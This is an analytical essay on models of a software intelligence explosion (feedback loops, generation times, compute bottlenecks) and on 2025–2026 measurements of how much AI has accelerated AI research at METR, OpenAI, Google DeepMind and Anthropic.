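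The final number depends heavily on these choices. Leaving out the allowance for improvements after initial training lowers the ratio from 1.2 to about 0.8, and progress slows from the start. Leaving out the hardware adjustment instead raises it to about 2.1. To account for this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and spread the probability evenly over it on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, 58 per cent of the range lies above 1, so the choice of range largely determines one of the paper's headline results, a probability of roughly 60 per cent that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump.

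In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the probability of at least three years of overall AI progress within one year was about 60 per cent, and of at least ten years about 20 per cent. For the same progress within four months, the probabilities were about 40 and 10 per cent. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently contributed half of overall progress and extra compute the other half, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

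Most of the acceleration comes from the initial jump. With every parameter at its median, the time software takes to double falls from three months to about 11 days as soon as the AI researchers start work. But the ratio starts only slightly above 1 and declines as software approaches its limits. It drops below 1 after eight doublings, which take less than three months. By then progress is only about 17 per cent faster than it was just after the initial jump, and afterwards it slows.

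Over the year, this median run produces about 26 doublings, equivalent to six and a half years of software progress, or a little over three years of overall progress. If the company had kept its initial eightfold speed-up, it would have made eight years of software progress. So the forecast of three years of progress in one results mostly from a sudden increase in the research workforce. The feedback loop matters more in the simulations with higher ratios and more distant limits.

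Earlier AI systems could make the jump less sudden. If AI speeds up research tenfold before it can replace every researcher, it will have found many of the easy improvements by then. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which the speed-up builds gradually, and their main conclusion didn't change.

The limits of software are the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI system able to replace researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They then add possible improvements on the brain, such as better teaching material, more relevant practice, and direct exchange of information between copies. In total, they estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software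 intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty is much larger than this range and that a wider range would put more weight on very dramatic explosions.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and place it between two views. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while Bostrom thought a transition to superintelligence within days or weeks was plausible. Davidson and Houlden think progress could be more than ten times as fast for a year, but not 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. Their estimate is useful for showing what follows from recent trends, but it gives much less reason to rule out the extremes because the model assumes that those trends continue smoothly.

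### Adding hardware and the wider economy

A software loop that is too weak to accelerate on its own might accelerate with help from other technologies. Suppose AI also designs better chips, so that research labour depends on chip performance multiplied by software efficiency. If the ratio λ/β is 0.6 for each technology, neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But when chip performance and software efficiency both double, research labour quadruples. With λ = 0.6 and β = 1, the growth rate of each then rises by about 15 per cent per doubling. In this simple case the two ratios add up to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1.

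*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, models a network of connected research sectors with two kinds of feedback. Research in one sector can make research in others more productive, and higher economic output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns. The second kind of feedback resembles Kremer's loop, except that the extra output pays for automated research instead of supporting a larger human population.

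In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI automates all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the formula reaches infinity within six years. Tasks that resist automation don't prevent this if AI takes them over quickly enough. The 5 per cent figure suggests that an explosion could happen before robots take over most of the economy. However, the assumption about software is much more demanding, and the researchers describe their simulation as simple.

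In the earlier evidence on chips, transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which seems to support a strong hardware loop. But Bloom and colleagues measured effort by total research spending, including equipment, and Chan and colleagues note that extra labour alone would bring a smaller return. Better chip designs also have to be manufactured, and new manufacturing capacity can take years to build, whereas a company can deploy improved software almost immediately.

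## 1985 to 2026: How sudden the change could be

Doubling times in these models can shrink towards zero because the equations allow each improvement to start producing further improvements immediately. In practice, a company needs time to test an idea, train a model and put it to work. How sudden an intelligence explosion could be depends on how short those delays can become.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

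Ord illustrates the extreme case with a model he credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do all the work of keeping Moore's law going, and computer speed doubles in the first two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computers become infinitely fast after four years.

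Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also included the cost of the machines. He assumed that human computer scientists double the computing power a dollar buys every four years, and that somebody spends a fixed sum each year on machines that do the same job:

yearly growth of the research community = spending × computing power per dollar

percentage growth of computing power per dollar = constant × size of the research community

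When machines do as much research as humans, the doubling time falls from four years to two. If a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community, the formula reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes it take less than five times as long.

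Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor. He also left out any fishing-out effect. Adding the small one that Bloom and colleagues measured for chips makes each doubling take 57 per cent as long as the last, instead of 50 per cent, and lengthens the four years in Ord's version to only 4.7.

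The roboticist Hans Moravec tested how far he could weaken his assumptions and still have growth reach infinity in a finite time. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, began with the case in which every discovery multiplies the speed of computers, which he soon called too optimistic. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and never becomes infinite. But if both the speed and the number of computers rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and growth again reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that growth takes a hundred times as long to reach infinity with an exponent of 1.01 in the growth equation as with an exponent of 2.

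In Ord's version of Moravec's refinement, a singularity occurs if the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the original ones, but not if they are only n times as fast. The table shows how long it takes to complete a given number of generations if the first takes two years.

| Generations completed | Each takes half as long as the last (years) | Generation n takes 1/n² as long as the first (years) | Generation n takes 1/n as long as the first (years) | Times halve but never fall below one month (years) |
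|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 87 |
| Infinitely many | 4.0 | 3.3 | no limit | no limit |

### Why a fixed delay rules out a singularity

Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. The term comes from biology, where it means the average time between the birth of parents and the birth of their children. The usual growth equation leaves out generation time.

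Suppose each turn of the loop takes one month and brings a finite improvement, however large. In three years the loop turns 36 times, and 36 finite improvements add up to a finite total. The same is true for any other date, so AI never becomes infinitely capable. The argument also holds if the turns vary in length, as long as none is shorter than some fixed minimum time.

Growth can still be very fast. Suppose AI starts at level 1 and each month adds the square of its current level. The levels at the end of successive months are 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10.7 trillion. The monthly growth rate rises from 100 per cent to 200, 600 and then 4,200, so growth is super-exponential, but the level is always finite. The continuous equation with the same exponent, p = 2, reaches infinity after one month, when the monthly version has only reached 2.

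Doubling times are therefore a poor guide to whether a singularity is coming. In the sixth month of the example, AI doubles about 22 times, or once every 1.4 days. The doubling time keeps shrinking toward zero while the generation time stays at one month.

Ord proves a general theorem about such loops. AI reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a limited period;
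- the improvements add up without limit.

If one condition fails, the other cannot make up for it. In the table, generation times that shrink as 1/n add up without limit, so no improvement per turn, however large, produces a singularity. If the times shrink as 1/n², even a fixed improvement per turn is enough to produce one. Ord concludes that we should normally expect a strong loop to produce super-exponential growth without a singularity, which is a rare borderline case in the continuous equations.

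The argument needs only a minimum delay before an improvement can contribute to the next one, so it still applies if AI companies develop many improvements at once instead of working in rounds. Ord gets the same result from a continuous model in which today's rate of improvement depends on how good AI was some fixed time ago.

The theorem offers little reassurance about the first few turns, as the monthly example shows. Its practical value is that it identifies generation time as something to measure, and Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report theirs.

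### What sets the generation time

AI development contains many loops of very different lengths. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. A better training method takes months to produce a better model, and Ord expects a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips to take decades. He thinks the seconds-long loops are the least likely to lead to large improvements, because they improve a small part of the system and leave the model itself unchanged.

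Training a leading model from scratch took about three months in early 2025. If every generation had to wait for a run of that length, there could be at most four generations a year. But Eth and Davidson argued that training gets faster. When researchers make training twice as efficient, a company can train either a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time.

Forethought, the research organisation that published their report, quantified this reply in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). The paper starts from a rough estimate that software has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company must also halve its training time, which takes one more doubling. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.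 Retraining matters more in an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, because the company then needs two.

Forethought also made simple spreadsheet models in which AI suddenly takes over all the research while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before the level of software in the formula becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Training run starts at 30 days | Training run starts at 100 days |
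|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

These delays are much more than 20 per cent because the company has had no time to shorten its training runs. With gradual automation, the runs would already be short by the time AI did all the research. Forethought thinks an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training times fall first, or unless companies can improve models a great deal without retraining them, for example by making them cheaper to run.

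The 20 per cent figure depends on a company being able to halve its training time by halving the computation. If some steps must run in sequence, retraining could slow progress much more. Ord also expects training times to reach a minimum eventually. Eth and Davidson's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that retraining would stop an acceleration, but it doesn't restore the case for a singularity.

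### Experiments and the limits of extra researchers

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a promising idea works. This takes experimental compute, the computing power an AI company spends on testing ideas rather than on final training runs or serving users. If AI supplied 100 times as much research labour and experimental compute stayed the same, the speed-up in research would depend on how easily labour can replace experiments.

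Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. A common formula, with equal weights on compute and labour, is

research input = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/elasticity. The table starts with one unit of each and shows how much faster progress becomes if it rises in proportion to research input.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
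|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 50 | 5,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

The case of one half is as if research consisted of thinking and then running an experiment, each taking half the time. With enough researchers, the thinking takes no time, but the experiments take as long as before, so progress can never become more than twice as fast.

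Any elasticity below 1 creates a ceiling of this kind. If ideas also get harder to find, progress must eventually slow, because research input stops rising while difficulty keeps increasing. Economists have estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that a similar figure for AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

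Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity. Economists usually estimate it from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Their data also reflect the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer or faster. In a small survey, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

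The ceilings also seem too low to Forethought. An elasticity of 0.7 implies that even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would make progress less than six times faster on today's chips. Such researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and run many of them on smaller models, which have no close equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. Its argument against copying figures from manufacturing is reasonable, but its own range is mostly a judgement about which speeds sound plausible.

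Researchers also disagree about which input is scarce. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those because companies use the efficiency gains to make their largest models better.

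*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tests both versions on data from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu looked at how the companies changed their ratio of research compute to staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Compute and staff are good substitutes if compute per employee rises by a larger percentage than wages do relative to the price of compute. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

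They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute used for training. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would have no effect. The two results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell, but leading models grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive.

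The data are too weak to decide between these versions. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, since calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, below the threshold.

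If the elasticity is below 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed group of human researchers would then cause an explosion even without AI.

### Algorithms that need scale

Limited compute could also hold back progress by making good ideas less valuable. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

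Gundlach and colleagues began with small models, removing or replacing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most individual improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain from multiplying their separate effects, because they partly overlapped. Even including inventions they didn't test themselves, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

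Most of the missing progress seems to come from improvements whose benefits grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They extrapolated that its advantage would be about 77 times at the scale of the largest models of 2017.

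Their reconstruction puts the total improvement by 2023 at 3,360-fold. The transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in their experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and leading models have many thousands of times more. But the gap between the two designs did widen within the experiments.

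Measured algorithmic efficiency could therefore keep rising without any new ideas. If a company kept using the same transformer design while its compute grew fourfold every year, its algorithms would seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. They would show no improvement when compared with an earlier transformer.

If the company's compute stopped growing, the yearly gain from the older invention would stop too. AI researchers would have to replace it with new discoveries, and small experiments might underestimate the ones that work best at large scale. A company with a fixed but enormous stock of chips could still make such discoveries, and each would bring a large gain at once, but the company could not rely on that gain continuing to grow.

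This also weakens one of Forethought's replies to the sceptics. Over the past ten years, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments fell. Forethought argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if those experiments were a bottleneck. But if much of the measured progress came from applying more computing power to a few inventions, its steady pace is poor evidence that small experiments are enough.

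### Cheaper AI and smarter AI

In Tadepalli's model, a software explosion requires AI both to use computing power more efficiently and to become capable of more tasks. In October 2026, he estimated from recent data whether each is improving quickly enough. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour per unit of computing power doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times AI doubles the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research, for the same increase in effort. Both must be above 1 for a software explosion.

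Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth, relying mainly on how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test had fallen. Together they suggest that AI labour becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the efficiency returns are 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

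For capability, Tadepalli used measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of the longest software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He used the time skilled people take to do METR's 96 test tasks to calculate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

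The efficiency condition is therefore likely to be the harder one to meet. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on input ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

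The capability estimate assumes that research work resembles METR's tasks, most of which have a clear measure of success, and that longer tasks are harder for AI. The model also leaves out the compute that companies need for experiments and training. Including these needs would add conditions for an explosion, so if the other assumptions stayed the same, it could lower the 49 per cent but not raise it.

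### Growth spurts

The strength of the loop can change as AI improves, so an acceleration that sustains itself today may not do so for long. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate this strength by adding up the effects of better algorithms on further improvement. One effect is direct, through the stock of existing ideas. Another is indirect, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. The strength of the indirect effect is the product of the strengths of its steps. Progress accelerates if the total of all the effects is above 1.

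Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly raises further improvement by 0.5 per cent. It also makes AI 0.9 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.7 per cent to further improvement. The total is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.13, so progress accelerates. If experiments then become scarce and the 0.7 falls to 0.4, the total is 0.86, and progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues think these numbers will probably change over time. They list possible shortages of human research judgement, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers.

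Even slight bottlenecks could make an explosion brief. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the company's research labour suddenly rises 900-fold, and they assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. The table keeps their values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, keeps a doubling time of three months before the jump, and ignores any limit to how good software can get. It changes only the elasticity, to the lower end of Forethought's preferred range.

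| | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace just after the jump, relative to before | 7.7 times | 4.0 times |
| Pace after ten doublings, relative to before | 10.9 times | 1.2 times |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.3 months | 14 months |

With an elasticity of 0.83, progress starts slowing as soon as AI takes over, because labour is already so plentiful that adding more has little effect. Software still improves a thousandfold in 14 months, about twice as fast as before the jump. Forethought expects such an elasticity to matter mainly in the late stages of an explosion, which is roughly right for the size of the initial jump, but whether progress then accelerates depends on the elasticity from the start. A company might avoid the slowdown by reorganising its research to need fewer experiments, which Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could do within weeks.

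Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

A minimum generation time would end the acceleration differently. Ord suggests that growth could begin at its human-driven rate and speed up as AI shortens each turn of the loop. It would then settle into much faster exponential growth once the turns can't get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches some limit. Suppose AI doubles with every turn, the first turn takes a year, and each later one takes 30 per cent less time, down to a minimum of one month. The acceleration lasts about three years and improves AI 128-fold. AI then doubles every month, a constant growth rate of about 4,000-fold a year.

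## 2025 and 2026: How much AI has sped up AI research

Most forecasters of an intelligence explosion had to guess how much AI would help its own developers. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators began to measure it, and their figures range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Some measure how long people take to do a task, others measure the value of what a researcher produces, and a few measure how fast AI models improve.

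### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose that researchers spend half their time coding, that AI makes coding ten times as fast, and that they keep the same mix of work. Ten hours of work (five of coding and five of everything else) then takes five and a half, so each researcher produces 1.8 times as much. But research also needs experimental compute, so on Davidson and Houlden's assumptions the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labour, to 1.35 times what it was. Software supplies only half of overall AI progress, so AI as a whole improves 1.17 times as fast.

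| What speeds up | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 10 |
| Each researcher's output | 1.8 |
| Software progress | 1.35 |
| Overall AI progress | 1.17 |

Even if coding took no time at all, overall progress would be only 1.21 times as fast. For overall progress to double in speed, software progress would have to triple in speed and researchers would have to get nine times as much done, so AI would have to help with much more than code. The numbers in the example are rough, but the gain shrinks at every step that depends partly on something AI has not sped up.

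### Timing individual tasks

The best-known measurement of task speed found a slowdown. In early 2025 METR, the nonprofit whose measurements of task length Tadepalli used, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly selecting the tasks on which they could use AI tools. METR (2025) found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers thought it had sped them up by about 20 per cent.

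METR also had an AI agent attempt a few of the same tasks alone. Its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. This may partly explain the slowdown, since a developer who accepts such code has to repair it later. Some developers were also new to the tools.

Models have improved so much since then that the 19 per cent figure has little bearing on current research. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates and the measured result matters more, because most later evidence on researchers' productivity comes from their own estimates.

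METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), these models probably do speed developers up materially, but the method no longer gives a reliable figure. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help a lot and did not want to work without it. This left the tasks on which AI helps least, so the raw data probably understate the gain.

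Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose four tasks would each take an hour without AI. A developer who gives all four to agents at the same time and checks on them in turn might finish them all after two hours. Each task then takes twice as long, even though the developer completes four hours of work in two hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of research tasks that the company's coding agents finish without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

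Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes core software engineering as the agents' weak spot. If agents take over the monitoring and people still write most of the difficult code, that code will take up a growing share of people's time.

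A success rate of 46 per cent also doesn't mean that researchers save 46 per cent of their time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, a researcher needs 20 minutes to brief the agent and check its work, and a failed attempt produces nothing usable.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two to four hours, March) | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 25% (serving code) | 2.6 | 1.2 |
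| 46% (two to four hours, October) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.0 | 3.1 |

The result depends heavily on the invented figure of 20 minutes for checking. If checking took an hour, agents with a success rate of 25 per cent would slow the researcher down. The success rate depends on which tasks people hand over. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would lower the rate even as the agents improve. But researchers may also learn what agents are good at and raise the rate by choosing tasks carefully.

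AI assistance is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. An AI company pays less than list price for its own models, but the chips running its coding agents can't run experiments at the same time.

### What researchers say they gain

People can finish tasks faster without producing much more of value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for a project's data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, so the speed-up is large, but it matters little to the project and nobody would have built it without AI.

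METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. Respondents reported a median speed-up of 3x from AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question's wording. For one of the value questions, METR also asked about other years, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

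METR expected two of its value questions to produce equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably, so people evidently find this kind of estimate hard. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

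METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain in a company survey in March 2026, where the median answer was that AI had raised their output fourfold. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now and estimate how long these would have taken without AI. That would overstate the gain, because staff would not do many of those tasks if AI had not made them quick. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

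### Eight times as much code

The amount of code produced is easier to measure than its value. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tries to work out what this implies about uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise their users' output. The conclusion is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

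He starts with a simple formula:

uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI has not helped with the other half, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa finds that varying this elasticity hardly changes the uplift.

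| Elasticity between code and other work | Code per hour, relative to before | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

At low elasticities, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free nearly half their time for other things. At high elasticities, code can replace other work, so researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour explains the same eightfold rise. The two effects almost cancel out.

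The calculation also rules out the fixed mix of work assumed in the example of coding made ten times as fast. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could at most double both, however fast coding became. Anthropic's staff must therefore have changed what they do, or much of the new code adds nothing.

Kwa takes seriously the possibility that AI makes code longer than it needs to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the true increase in output is 4.4-fold rather than 8-fold. Using that figure in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code lowers the uplift to about 2. But verbosity can't easily explain the trend, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was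 2.5 times its old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters.

People also use AI to write code of so little value that they would never have written it by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. The model assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but he admits that some may simply enjoy coding with AI. This assumption seems the weakest part of the argument, since developers in METR's trial chose tools that slowed them down. After these adjustments, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

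A reader who replied to Kwa said his team could test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before, which may be a common experience. If the same is true of AI research, a company could write much more code and run many more experiments with only a small increase in discoveries.

Similar caution applies to OpenAI's activity figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this counts how long agents run, whether or not they achieve anything. OpenAI's post also reports more code and more experiments, but concedes that overall progress probably won't increase as much as either.

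Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to get from uplift to the pace of research:

research speed-up = uplift^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With no extra compute, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 is needed to make it twice as fast. Kwa's result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. The company added that AI was helping mainly with engineering and much less with research judgement.

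### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Measuring how fast models improve avoids having to infer progress from code output or opinions. Google DeepMind did this in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to a Decrypt article that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

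The lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview the following month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, a much weaker sense than AI building its successors alone.

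Both accounts could be true. Steady progress requires growing research effort, and AI may now be supplying some of the growth that used to come from hiring. AI could then be a major factor in DeepMind's progress without making it faster than before. But the October finding is better evidence on whether progress has sped up, because it rests on a measured trend, whereas the News International article cites only the interview and a faster series of releases.

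### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic more closely than any outside group had previously studied such a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but did get free use of Anthropic's models. It did not have unrestricted use of the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

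The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
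| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Taking its other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

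"Well-specified" tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, so Salvaggio's objection that gains on such tasks may not carry over to the rest of research applies here too. Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solve most of the questions. In a later METR post about publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

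METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The published data don't show which explanation is correct. If the first is, the acceleration at Anthropic would be smaller than 1.9.

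METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced the change of pace in late 2025. Applying that share to the main estimate implies that AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

According to Chan and Huamani, METR found no bottleneck in the company's computing power or data. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that this might soon change.

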